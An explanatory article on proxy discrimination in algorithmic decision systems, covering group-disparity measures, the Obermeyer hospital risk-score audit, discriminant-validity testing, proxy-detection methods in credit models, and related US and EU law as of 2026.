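# Testing AI systems for proxy discrimination and measuring their impact on affected groups

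## What proxy discrimination is and how group impact is measured

Proxy discrimination occurs when a decision system disadvantages a protected group because it relies on information that stands in for a characteristic such as race, sex or age. Many countries forbid employers, lenders, landlords and public bodies from basing certain decisions on these characteristics, called protected attributes. Organisations increasingly use statistical models trained on past records to make these decisions or do the initial screening, and developers typically withhold the protected attributes from the models.

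The disadvantage can remain even when race is left out of the inputs, and inspecting the list of inputs will not reveal it. Finding it requires comparing how the model treats different groups, then judging whether any difference has an acceptable reason. The comparison is mostly simple arithmetic, but the judgement is harder, and some common measures already include such a judgement.

### Why removing the protected attribute is not enough

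Suppose a lender approves everyone who lives in postcode X and refuses everyone else. Of 1,000 applicants, 600 belong to group A and 400 to group B, but the lender has no record of who belongs to which. In group A, 420 applicants live in X, and in group B, 200 do, so the lender approves 70% of A and 50% of B. The postcode acts as a proxy variable, an input that is not a protected attribute but carries information about one.

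The postcode carries very little information about any one applicant's group. Guessing each applicant's group from the postcode (A for residents of X, B for everyone else) would be right 620 times in 1,000, while guessing A every time would be right 600 times. An input that is nearly useless for identifying an individual's group can still create a gap of 20 percentage points between groups, because the lender applies it to everybody in the same direction.

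A model can learn to use proxies for a protected attribute without anyone writing a rule that tells it to. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* gives the example of a bank that trains a system on twenty years of lending data with no information about skin colour. If one group defaulted more often in those years, for whatever reason, inputs that differ between the groups will help to predict default, and a learning algorithm that rewards accuracy will give them weight. Researchers use the term "redundant encoding" for cases like this, where group membership can be inferred from the remaining data after the protected column is deleted. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, names ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as inputs that look neutral but can carry the same information as the protected attribute. Combinations of data, such as a person's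 browsing history, can do the same. For this reason, according to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), "fairness through unawareness", the policy of only dropping the protected column, does not work.

Dropping the proxy variables as well would remove useful information. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst observed that criteria relevant to a decision are often also reliable proxies for group membership. Income is an example. A lender who dropped every variable that correlates with membership of group B would also lose much of the information that separates good credit risks from bad ones.

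The word "proxy" can also describe the outcome a model is trained to predict. What users care about is often not on record, so developers train the model on a measurable substitute, called a proxy target. In 2017 Amazon was developing a CV-screening model, which the company says it never used. The model was based on past hiring decisions from years when Amazon had hired mainly men for technical jobs. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* that such decisions are an incomplete measurement of how good an employee someone would be. The model also marked applicants down for words that revealed their sex, such as the name of a women's college. Those words were proxy variables, and deleting them would not have made the target any less skewed.

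Some testers also use "proxy" to describe an estimate of group membership. Lenders rarely know their applicants' race, so auditors estimate it, usually from surname and address, and may call the result a "proxied" attribute. "Imputed group membership" is a clearer name. A surname can therefore be a proxy variable when a model uses it to make a decision, but an auditor can also use it to estimate race and test whom the decision hurt.

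### Treatment and impact

US law recognises two theories of harm. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group more than others, without sufficient justification. A lender who asked applicants for their group and rejected those in group B would commit disparate treatment. The postcode rule looks more like disparate impact, although Sharma notes that a model built on strong proxy variables could also be challenged as disparate treatment.

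Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* sets out the three steps of a disparate impact claim in employment. First, the claimants show, usually with statistics, that a practice disproportionately screens out a protected group, though this doesn't settle the case. The employer can then answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if that answer succeeds, the claimants may win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another procedure or model that serves the same purpose about as well with smaller group disparities. Very few cases succeed this way.

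EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), which covers racial and ethnic origin, defines direct discrimination as less favourable treatment on grounds of that origin. Indirect discrimination is an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" that puts people of a particular origin at a disadvantage, unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The EU's Court of Justice applied the same distinction to sex in *Kalliri*, a case about a rule that barred anyone shorter than 1.70 metres from the police. The rule did not mention sex, but it excluded far more women than men, and the court treated it as indirect discrimination.

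The American and European pairs roughly correspond, but they differ on intent. As Weerts and colleagues explain, disparate treatment requires an intention to discriminate, while direct discrimination does not. The European court has also held that some proxies, such as pregnancy for sex, are so closely tied to a protected attribute that using them amounts to direct discrimination. It did not treat country of birth as such a proxy for ethnic origin in a case about a credit institution that ran extra identity checks on customers born outside the EU. The classification matters because, as *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, 2024) notes, direct discrimination generally cannot be objectively justified, so a directly discriminatory algorithm will usually be unlawful however accurate it is.

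### Three numbers for one gap

The postcode lender approves 70% of group A and 50% of group B. The simplest measure of group impact is the difference between these rates, which is 20 percentage points.

The adverse impact ratio divides instead: one group's rate of favourable outcomes over that of the comparison group. Here it is 50/70, or 0.71.

A third measure is the number of additional people in a group who would have been approved at the other group's rate. At A's rate, the lender would have approved 280 of B's 400 applicants. It approved 200, so B is 80 approvals short of parity.

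Lenders and employers focus most on the ratio because it has a benchmark. In 1978, four US agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), issued joint guidelines on how employers select staff. Under these guidelines, the agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). The postcode lender's ratio of 0.71 would fall below this threshold if the guidelines applied to lending.

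Raghavan and Kim show that this threshold, often called the four-fifths rule, has never been a legal rule. The agencies wrote it as a rule of thumb to direct their own attention to serious discrepancies, and American courts have treated a ratio below 0.80 as neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact. Under the guidelines themselves, a smaller difference can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. The rule of thumb may not last, because the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has called the guidelines' reading of the employment statute unconstitutional. The EEOC has also proposed to rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

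European courts have no equivalent number. In the *Seymour-Smith* case, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women in the workforce met a two-year employment requirement for dismissal compensation, a ratio of 0.89. The Court of Justice did not think this showed that a "considerably smaller percentage" of women could meet it. Weerts and colleagues find no consistent use of statistics in the court's decisions, and any thresholds it applies often remain implicit, so the ruling is weak evidence of a general threshold below 0.89. Developers therefore have no set value of a fairness measure that will satisfy EU law.

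### Comparing people who are alike

The lender might object that the groups differ in income, and that any sensible lender would approve more of the people who earn more. Splitting the applicants by income gives this:

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 360 of 400 (90%) | 135 of 150 (90%) | 0 points |
| Low income | 60 of 200 (30%) | 65 of 250 (26%) | 4 points |
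| Everyone | 420 of 600 (70%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 20 points |

Most of the raw gap disappears when applicants are compared within income bands. The lender approved high earners at the same rate in both groups, and among low earners the ratio is 0.87, above the four-fifths line. The overall gap is much larger because 62.5% of the applicants in B have low incomes, compared with a third of those in A. The lender approved 200 applicants in B. If it had approved them at A's rate for their own income band, it would have approved 210, so the shortfall drops from 80 people to 10.

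Conditional demographic parity requires equal average outcomes across groups among people who are alike on factors accepted as legitimate. The postcode lender satisfies it for high earners and narrowly fails it for low earners. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) proposes a similar measure, conditional demographic disparity, as a minimal standard of statistical evidence in European cases about automated systems. Among people who are alike on those factors, it compares a group's share of those who get the bad outcome with its share of those who get the good one. Among low earners, group B makes up 57% of refused applicants and 52% of approved ones, so a disparity remains. Among high earners, both shares are 27%.

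The table does not clear the lender. The lender never looked at anyone's income, and it approved 90% of high earners because 90% of them live in postcode X. Conditioning on income shows that the gap mostly follows income, but not why the lender chose the rule or whether postcode helps predict repayment once income is known.

The result also depends on which factors the tester conditions on, and any rule will pass if the list of legitimate factors is broad enough. Suppose the lender persuades a regulator that postcode is a legitimate factor. The lender approves all applicants from both groups inside X and none outside it, so the conditional gap is zero even though the rule uses only the proxy variable.

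Someone has to decide whether income belongs on the list, because statistics cannot settle that. In US employment cases the question is one of business necessity, and in the EU it is one of objective justification, which courts assess case by case. Regulators sometimes name permitted factors in advance, and sometimes industry custom decides. Sharma observes that practitioners have agreed to treat credit scores as acceptable even though they differ between demographic groups. There are reasonable arguments for and against including income. A borrower's earnings bear directly on the ability to repay, and the EU's anti-discrimination directives do not protect people against disadvantage by income. But earnings may themselves reflect earlier discrimination. Weerts and colleagues give the example of employers who base a new recruit's pay on their previous salary. Women who earned less than men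 in their last job then earn less in the next one too, so the practice could count as indirect sex discrimination. A tester who conditions on past salary would exclude that harm from the measurement. It is sensible to report both figures, 80 and 10, and explain the difference.

### Errors, calibration and scores

Approval rates don't measure whether decisions were correct. Suppose the lender drops the postcode rule and buys a model that flags applicants predicted to default. The false positive rate is the share flagged among applicants who would have repaid, and the false negative rate is the share not flagged among those who would have defaulted. A false positive denies a reliable applicant a loan, while a false negative costs the lender money and may leave the borrower with a debt they cannot pay.

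A model is calibrated across groups if people with the same predicted risk default at the same rate in each group. Without calibration, a "60% risk" means a different default rate for group A than for group B.

Some models produce a score and leave the decision to somebody else. For these, testers can use the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely the scores spread). If group A averages 680 points and group B 650, with a standard deviation of 60 in each group, the standardised mean difference is 0.5. This measure needs no cut-off, whereas the adverse impact ratio can change with the cut-off chosen. If these scores follow a bell curve, a pass mark of 620 lets through 84% of A and 69% of B, for an adverse impact ratio of 0.82. A pass mark of 700 lets through 37% and 20%, and the ratio drops to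 0.55. Raghavan and Kim warn that a developer could choose a cut-off to equalise selection rates while the underlying ranking still favours one group. This matters a great deal if a recruiter later works down the ranking from the top.

It would be convenient if a fair model did well on all of these measures. In general it cannot. The obstacle is the base rate, the share of each group that actually defaults. Take 100 people in each group, of whom 20 default in A and 40 in B, and a model that is equally well calibrated for both:

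| | Group A (20 default) | Group B (40 default) |
|---|---|---|
| People the model flags | 20, of whom 12 default (60%) | 60, of whom 36 default (60%) |
| People it lets through | 80, of whom 8 default (10%) | 40, of whom 4 default (10%) |
| False positive rate | 8 of 80 (10%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| False negative rate | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |

In both groups, 60% of flagged borrowers default, but a reliable borrower in B is four times as likely to be flagged as one in A. If the model instead had the same error rates in B as in A, it would wrongly flag 10% of B's reliable borrowers and miss 40% of its defaulters. It would therefore flag 6 of the 60 reliable borrowers and 24 of the 40 defaulters. Of those 30 people, 80% would default, compared with 60% of those flagged in A.

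No cleverer model of the same imperfect kind would escape this, because the quantities are tied together by arithmetic. Write *p* for the base rate, *v* for the share of flagged people who default, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate. Then:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × (1 − FNR)

If *v* and FNR are the same for both groups but *p* differs, FPR must also differ unless the model never errs. Huang and Hooker (2026) conclude in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* that choosing a fairness criterion involves a moral commitment, and that a tester who checks one criterion when the law uses another may reach the wrong verdict. Someone who cares most about reliable borrowers in B will want equal false positive rates, while the lender, who needs a score to mean the same thing for every applicant, will want calibration.

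Both kinds of measure also require data on actual outcomes, which a lender often has only for the people it approved. It can't observe whether the people it refused would have repaid. The problem is deeper when the recorded outcome is a proxy target, because calibration then means only that the scores agree with the records. If the records understate one group's need or merit, a perfectly calibrated model will too.

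### Significance, size and severity

A gap between two groups may be due to chance. Raghavan and Kim imagine two firms that each hire 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, for a ratio of 0.67. One firm had 100 applicants of each sex and the other had 10. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the four-fifths guideline would have indicated adverse impact against men. Tests of statistical significance estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. In a simple version of such a test, this would happen about 10% of the time for the larger firm and more than half the time for the smaller one, so neither gap would meet the common 5% standard.

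Practical significance is whether a gap is big enough to matter, which is separate from statistical significance. In the postcode example, low earners had approval rates of 30% and 26%. With 200 and 250 applicants, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 35% of the time. With ten times as many applicants and the same percentages, that figure drops to about 0.3%. The 4-point gap is no more important than before, but we can be more certain that it isn't due to chance. Huang and Hooker note that any nonzero gap becomes statistically significant with enough data, while a serious gap can go undetected with too little. They add that a non-significant result is not evidence of fairness, since the tester may just have had too few cases.

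Even when the ratio shows a large and certain disparity, it is a poor measure of how many people are affected. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer who hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one who hires 90% and 73%. The selective employer's ratio is 0.75, below the four-fifths line, and the other's is 0.81, above it. But for every 1,000 Black applicants, the selective employer turns away 5 more than it would at the white rate, and the other turns away 170 more. The ratio also depends on which outcome the tester counts. The second employer rejects 27% of Black applicants and 10% of white ones, so its rejection rate is nearly three times as high for Black applicants.

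Counting the people affected doesn't measure how much each of them loses. If the postcode lender issues store cards with a £300 limit, its 80 missing approvals amount to £24,000 of credit, less than a single wrongly refused mortgage. The adverse impact ratio would be 0.71 whether the lender offered store cards or mortgages. In EU law, the seriousness of the loss matters at the objective justification stage, where, according to Weerts and colleagues, the outcome depends on the significance of the harm as well as the legitimacy of the aim.

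## A hospital risk score that predicted cost instead of need

A proxy target can disadvantage a group even when none of the inputs looks suspicious. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., *Science*, 2019) documents a large example, a commercial risk score that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. The developers had excluded race from the inputs, yet Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

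### What the score did

The extra care comes from "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex health needs dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals limit the places and try to give them to the patients with the greatest needs, assuming they will benefit most. The researchers cite industry estimates that tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the US each year.

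The algorithm uses a year of a patient's insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for enrolment and asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues had data that outside auditors rarely get: the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the outcome its developers had trained it to predict, and the patients' later health and costs. The sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015, whose race was self-reported in hospital records.

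Comparing selection rates under the four-fifths rule of thumb would have shown no adverse impact on Black patients. They made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off, so the algorithm selected them at about 1.6 times the white rate. But they also had more active chronic illnesses, 1.90 on average against 1.20, so a score that tracked need should have selected them at a higher rate than white patients, and selection rates alone can't show whether 17.7% was high enough.

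### The audit

Testers could repeat the audit's four steps on other models. They would name the outcome that matters, find measures of it other than the one the model predicts, compare those measures across groups at equal scores, and retrain the model on other targets to see which people each version selects.

Need for care was the outcome that mattered, because the programme existed to meet it. The researchers measured need by counting each patient's active chronic conditions, using diagnoses in the hospital's electronic records. They also used blood pressure readings and laboratory results for diabetes, kidney failure, cholesterol and anaemia.

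Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Across the range of scores, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, was 0.6 points higher. Earlier clinical research links differences of that size to differences of 7.6% and 30%, respectively, in death rates.

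The result of this calibration test depends on which outcome the tester uses. The algorithm fails when the outcome is illness but roughly passes when it is cost. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

Both results can be true because hospitals and doctors spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. After accounting for which illnesses they had, the difference was $1,144. An accurate forecast of spending will therefore tend to rank a Black patient below an equally sick white patient, and making the forecast more accurate would not fix this.

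Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to the relationship between patients and doctors. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors, and those with Black doctors took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care. Consistent with this account, Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

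### From 17.7% to 46.5%, or to 26.7%

The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation involving patients just above and just below the 97th percentile. Whenever a white patient above the cutoff had fewer chronic conditions than a Black patient below it, the researchers swapped the two, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, which would move 288 of every 1,000 places from white to Black patients.

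The 46.5% figure is not an estimate of what a better algorithm would deliver, because the simulation used the patients' actual conditions, which a real model would have to predict. The simulation also swapped patients in only one direction, so a sick white patient below the line never replaced anyone.

The last step of the audit gives a more realistic figure. The researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of the data, leaving out race and changing only the target. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. They tested the models on the remaining third. The table shows what share of each outcome came from patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's predictions.

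| Target of the model | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of patients selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models perform similarly by the usual measures, with no column of outcomes varying by more than 4.4 percentage points. Yet the Black share of the selected patients nearly doubles between the first row and the last. A developer who compared only predictive performance would have had little reason to think the choice of target mattered so much.

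Doctors' review of the scores corrected only a small part of the problem, so it was a weak substitute for a better prediction target. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health within each score band would have made it 26.9%.

### Every measure of need is imperfect

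The number of chronic conditions is arguably a proxy target too, because it comes from diagnoses, and doctors can only diagnose patients who reach them. Obermeyer and colleagues concede that there is "no single, precise way to measure" health.

The objection is right, but it does little to defend the cost model. If one group sees doctors less often, its records probably understate its illness, so the true gap would be larger than the measured one. Black patients in the sample averaged 4.31 outpatient visits a year and white patients 4.94, although the Black patients were sicker. The laboratory results provide a further check because, although somebody has to order a blood test, its result does not depend on a doctor's opinion of the patient. When several measures with different weaknesses agree, an error in one of them is unlikely to explain the result.

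The objection is stronger against any claim to know the right Black share, which could be 21.0%, 26.7% or another figure depending on what the programme is for. Total cost looks like the wrong target even if a hospital's aim is to save money, though the researchers accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice for that purpose. These programmes mainly prevent emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care, so avoidable cost would fit the aim better. Making that change alone raised the Black share from 14.1% to 21.0%.

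None of the three models tests the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most. To test it, a hospital would have to estimate how much the programme changes each patient's health, which is much harder than predicting illness.

### A statistical test for predicting the wrong thing

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a test for settings like this, where nobody can observe the outcome users care about. The idea comes from psychology, where a questionnaire has discriminant validity if it doesn't measure something it wasn't meant to. A depression scale that mainly picked up anxiety would lack it. Coston applies this to models that predict yes-or-no outcomes. The tester names one or more permissible outcomes, reasonable stand-ins for the real goal, and an impermissible one, such as race or a medical condition the model isn't meant to predict.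 The model should predict the permissible outcomes better than the impermissible one.

The test starts from the pessimistic assumption and asks whether the data can overturn it. Write *L* for the loss, a penalty that grows as a prediction gets further from what happened. With one permissible outcome, the null hypothesis is:

average *L* (impermissible) ≤ average *L* (permissible)

With several permissible outcomes, the model has to predict every one of them better than the impermissible outcome. The procedure runs as follows:

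1. Using data set aside for the purpose, convert the model's score into a probability for each outcome separately. This matters because a score built to predict grades, for example, isn't on the right scale for predicting race.
2. Calculate each person's loss on each outcome.
3. With one permissible outcome, test whether the impermissible loss is systematically larger. With several, rank the losses within each person and test whether the impermissible outcome tends to rank worst.
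4. Apply a stricter threshold when testing several models or several impermissible outcomes, since repeated tests make a lucky pass more likely.

Passing the test is evidence that the model predicts the permissible outcomes better, but failing it is inconclusive, because the cause could be the model or too small a sample.

Coston tried the test on law school records, using a model that predicted above-median first-year grades from admission test scores and undergraduate grades. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which it predicted worse than all three of these outcomes for 45.7% of people and better than all three for only 2.4%. It did not pass for race, which it predicted better than all three for 91%. A version trained with a penalty for retaining information about race did not pass either.

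The race result is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93% of people in these data are white. Someone who knew nothing about an applicant could guess a 93% chance that the applicant is white and a 50% chance of above-median grades. Under the logarithmic loss that Coston uses, the guess about race has a loss of 0.07 when the applicant is white, while the guess about grades always has a loss of 0.69. Race would therefore look "better predicted" than grades for 93% of applicants, without any information from the model. A check on family income in the paper shows the same pattern. About 8% of applicants had high family incomes, and the model could barely distinguish them from the rest, yet its loss was lower on income than on grades for 92% of applicants.

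Other evidence suggests that the original law school model did carry information about race. It would score a randomly chosen white applicant higher than a randomly chosen non-white applicant 89% of the time, compared with 63% for first-year grades. So the concern may well be justified, but the test doesn't establish it. The problem should shrink if the tester chooses outcomes that are about equally common.

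The second trial tested COMPAS, a score that American courts have used to assess the risk of reoffending, with re-arrest within two years as the permissible outcome. COMPAS did not pass the test for whether a person was under 25 (*p* ≈ 1), and it narrowly missed for race, with a *p*-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Coston warns that a pass would not have shown that re-arrest is a good measure of crime, because a model can predict a permissible outcome very well even if that outcome is a bad measure.

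Coston did not test health data, and race would be an awkward impermissible outcome for the hospital score. Black patients' average score was at the 52nd percentile and white patients' at the 50th, so the score predicted race poorly even though its use disadvantaged Black patients. High cost would make more sense as the impermissible outcome, with serious illness as the permissible one. The tester could define these as the top 3% of patients by cost and by illness, which would make the two outcomes equally common. A model trained on cost would probably have difficulty passing.

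### Repairs and rules since 2019

When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed the target to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the inputs and training method the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. They planned to build a better predictor into a future version of the product. That would fix only one vendor's product, though, and when the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms in 2016, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

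US regulators later required hospitals that use such tools to address discrimination. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a rule in the Federal Register (2024) that covers "patient care decision support tools" in § 92.210. The rule applies to AI and clinical algorithms, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*. Those it covers must take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination when they use the tools, according to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*.

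That provision, Section 92.210, is still in force in late 2026. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down only the parts of the rule that extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity, and HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) confirms that the rest of the rule remains in effect.

In July 2026 HHS (2026) announced the end of disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. The change took effect immediately and without public comment, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. This score's developers left race out and had a plausible reason for predicting cost, so a complaint about a score like it would have to rely on its effects. HHS's Title VI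 regulations no longer allow that kind of claim. Section 1557 has its own rule, but it draws on older civil rights statutes, so the change may also influence how HHS applies § 92.210.

Vendors' disclosure duties are about to shrink too. Since January 2025, federally certified health record software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 pieces of information about it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include who built the tool, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists the tool's output and intended use. Those two entries could have exposed the problem with the hospital score, since its output was predicted spending but its intended use was finding patients with complex needs.

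In October 2026, ONC, the health technology office within HHS, finalised a rule that eliminates these "model cards" (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). When it proposed the change, ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) had compared the cards to nutrition labels in a letter about the proposal. The rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, and some amendments follow on 1 January 2027 (ONC, 2026, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). As of early December 2026, the disclosure duty therefore formally remains in force for a few more weeks.

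## Screening the inputs of a credit model

The fault in the hospital score lay in what its developers had trained it to predict, so nobody would have found it by checking the inputs. Lenders still put a lot of work into checking inputs, partly to avoid claims of disparate treatment. In US lending, the protected attributes include race, sex, age and marital status.

Staff usually review the candidate variables and object to any that look like stand-ins for a protected attribute, and analysts then look for variables that correlate strongly with one. Sharma cites interviews with practitioners who say that institutions often keep green, yellow and red lists, which in effect set out the variables that modellers may use, should discuss or must avoid. Lenders typically drop the variables they judge to be proxies.

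Each lender decides how strong a correlation must be to put a variable on the red list. One practitioner complained that there are "still no metrics or no concrete, crispy, guidance" from regulators. The lists also depend on how a lender defines a proxy, and the definitions in use would sort the same variables differently.

### Competing definitions

The simplest definition of a proxy depends only on how an input relates to the group. Weerts uses the term "proxy capacity" for how well someone could recreate the protected attribute from the input. A lender can estimate this without a finished model or any repayment records, which helps when there are thousands of variables to review.

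Almost everything correlates a little with race or sex, and the strength of the correlation depends on which population the tester measures. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) imagines an input that has no correlation with a protected attribute worldwide, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. A lender's own applicants may differ from all four populations.

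Capacity also covers cases that few people would call discrimination. In Tschantz's example, a model predicts sickle-cell anaemia from a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele. The test result correlates with race, but the model uses it because the allele causes the disease.

The US Federal Reserve's definition, as Sharma reports it, excludes that case. An input is a proxy only if it is associated with the group and predicts the outcome entirely through that association. A lender can check this by testing whether the input still predicts the outcome within each group. Suppose that 10% of group A and 20% of group B default, wherever they live. In the postcode example, 13% of applicants inside postcode X would default, compared with 15% of those outside it. Postcode would help to predict default across all applicants but not within either group, so it would be a proxy. If people outside X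 also defaulted more often within each group, postcode would not be a proxy under this definition, however closely it tracked group membership.

*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) uses a similar but wider definition, which requires only that an input's usefulness derive "at least in part" from its link with the protected trait. In one hypothetical example, a life insurer's model charges more to members of a Facebook group that wants African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which are highly predictive of certain cancers. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers, so the insurer discriminates by proxy on genetic information. African Americans also pay more on average, but their race is not the reason membership predicts claims, so Prince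 and Schwarcz would call this disparate impact, not proxy discrimination by race.

The difference between "entirely" and "in part" matters because most real inputs probably carry mixed information. A postcode that reflects both an area's job market and its racial make-up would pass under the Federal Reserve's wording but could fail under Prince and Schwarcz's.

Sharma objects that under the Federal Reserve's definition, whether a variable is a proxy depends on the prediction task, so the same variable could be a proxy in one model and not in another. This makes it harder to keep a permanent list of prohibited variables, but it isn't obviously a flaw, since an input may well help predict whether someone will repay a mortgage but not whether they will repay a store card. A more serious problem is that an almost perfect substitute for race could pass if it had a little predictive power of its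 own.

A third approach is to look inside the finished model, because a variable can reveal the group without affecting any decision, and a model can combine its inputs into a proxy that isn't on the input list. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that breaks a model into components, such as the branches of a decision tree, and searches for those that are both associated with the group and influential on the output. The method measures influence by replacing a component's value for one person with its value for another person chosen at random, and estimating how often the decision changes. A human reviewer then judges whether each component found this way is acceptable.

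This approach can expose proxies that comparisons of outcomes miss. In one example, a bank infers race from zip codes and lends to people in white areas. To hide this, it also offers loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and will probably decline. Its offers then show no association with race, but anyone who can inspect the model can still find the step that sorts applicants by zip code.

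Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree on the records of 125 Japanese credit applicants, leaving out gender. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between the tree's decisions and gender was only 0.005. The question at the top of the tree, whether the applicant was jobless, had an association with gender of 0.020. With so few applicants, both figures could easily be noise, but the example shows how a component of a model can be more closely associated with a group than the model's decisions are. Datta and colleagues suggest that a lender might justify asking about joblessness as a business necessity.

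Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, adapted the method to models that add up weighted inputs:

*Ŷ* = β₁*X*₁ + β₂*X*₂ + … + βₙ*X*ₙ

A component *P* takes a fraction of each term, anywhere from none of it to all of it:

*P* = α₁β₁*X*₁ + α₂β₂*X*₂ + … + αₙβₙ*X*ₙ, with each α between 0 and 1

For a component *P* of the model's prediction *Ŷ*, association is the squared correlation between *P* and the protected attribute, and influence is the variance of *P* divided by the variance of *Ŷ*. The tester sets a minimum association, and an optimisation routine searches for the most influential component that reaches it, so nobody has to guess in advance which inputs might combine into a proxy.

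Yeom and colleagues applied this method to Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which the city's police used to score people's risk of being involved in a shooting. Without access to the model, they trained a substitute on 290,085 people's records. The substitute explained about 80% of the variation in the scores and contained only weak proxies for race. The most influential component with an association of 0.01 (a correlation of 0.1) had an influence of 0.88, but at an association of 0.05 the influence was below 0.01. When the researchers treated gang membership as a legitimate input, no remaining proxy had an association above 0.033. This exemption relies on accurate records of who belongs to a gang.

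Tschantz breaks these definitions into conditions that can hold separately. The basic conditions are that the input can reveal the group, that the model uses the input, that it does not use the protected attribute directly, and that its decisions differ between groups. Other conditions concern whether the use of the proxy causes the difference in decisions, whether the model uses the input because it reveals the group, and whether it does so because the model lacks the protected attribute. Datta and colleagues require that the input can reveal the group and that the model uses it, while Prince and Schwarcz require that the model use the input because it can reveal the group. The more of these conditions hold, and the more strongly, the better the case for calling something proxy discrimination.

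Tschantz concludes that no single definition of proxy discrimination is correct, and that any attempt to define and eliminate it in general will be either artificially narrow or so broad that it forbids almost all classification. This is a good reason to distrust an all-purpose proxy detector. A lender can still use a narrower test if it is clear about what the test detects.

### Small pockets and harmless-looking combinations

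Correlation summarises a whole population, so it can miss an input that reveals the group of only a few people. Those few may still matter legally. In the British case *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Men aged 60 to 64 therefore had to pay when women of the same age did not. As Weerts explains, it made no difference that most men were unaffected, because only men lost out.

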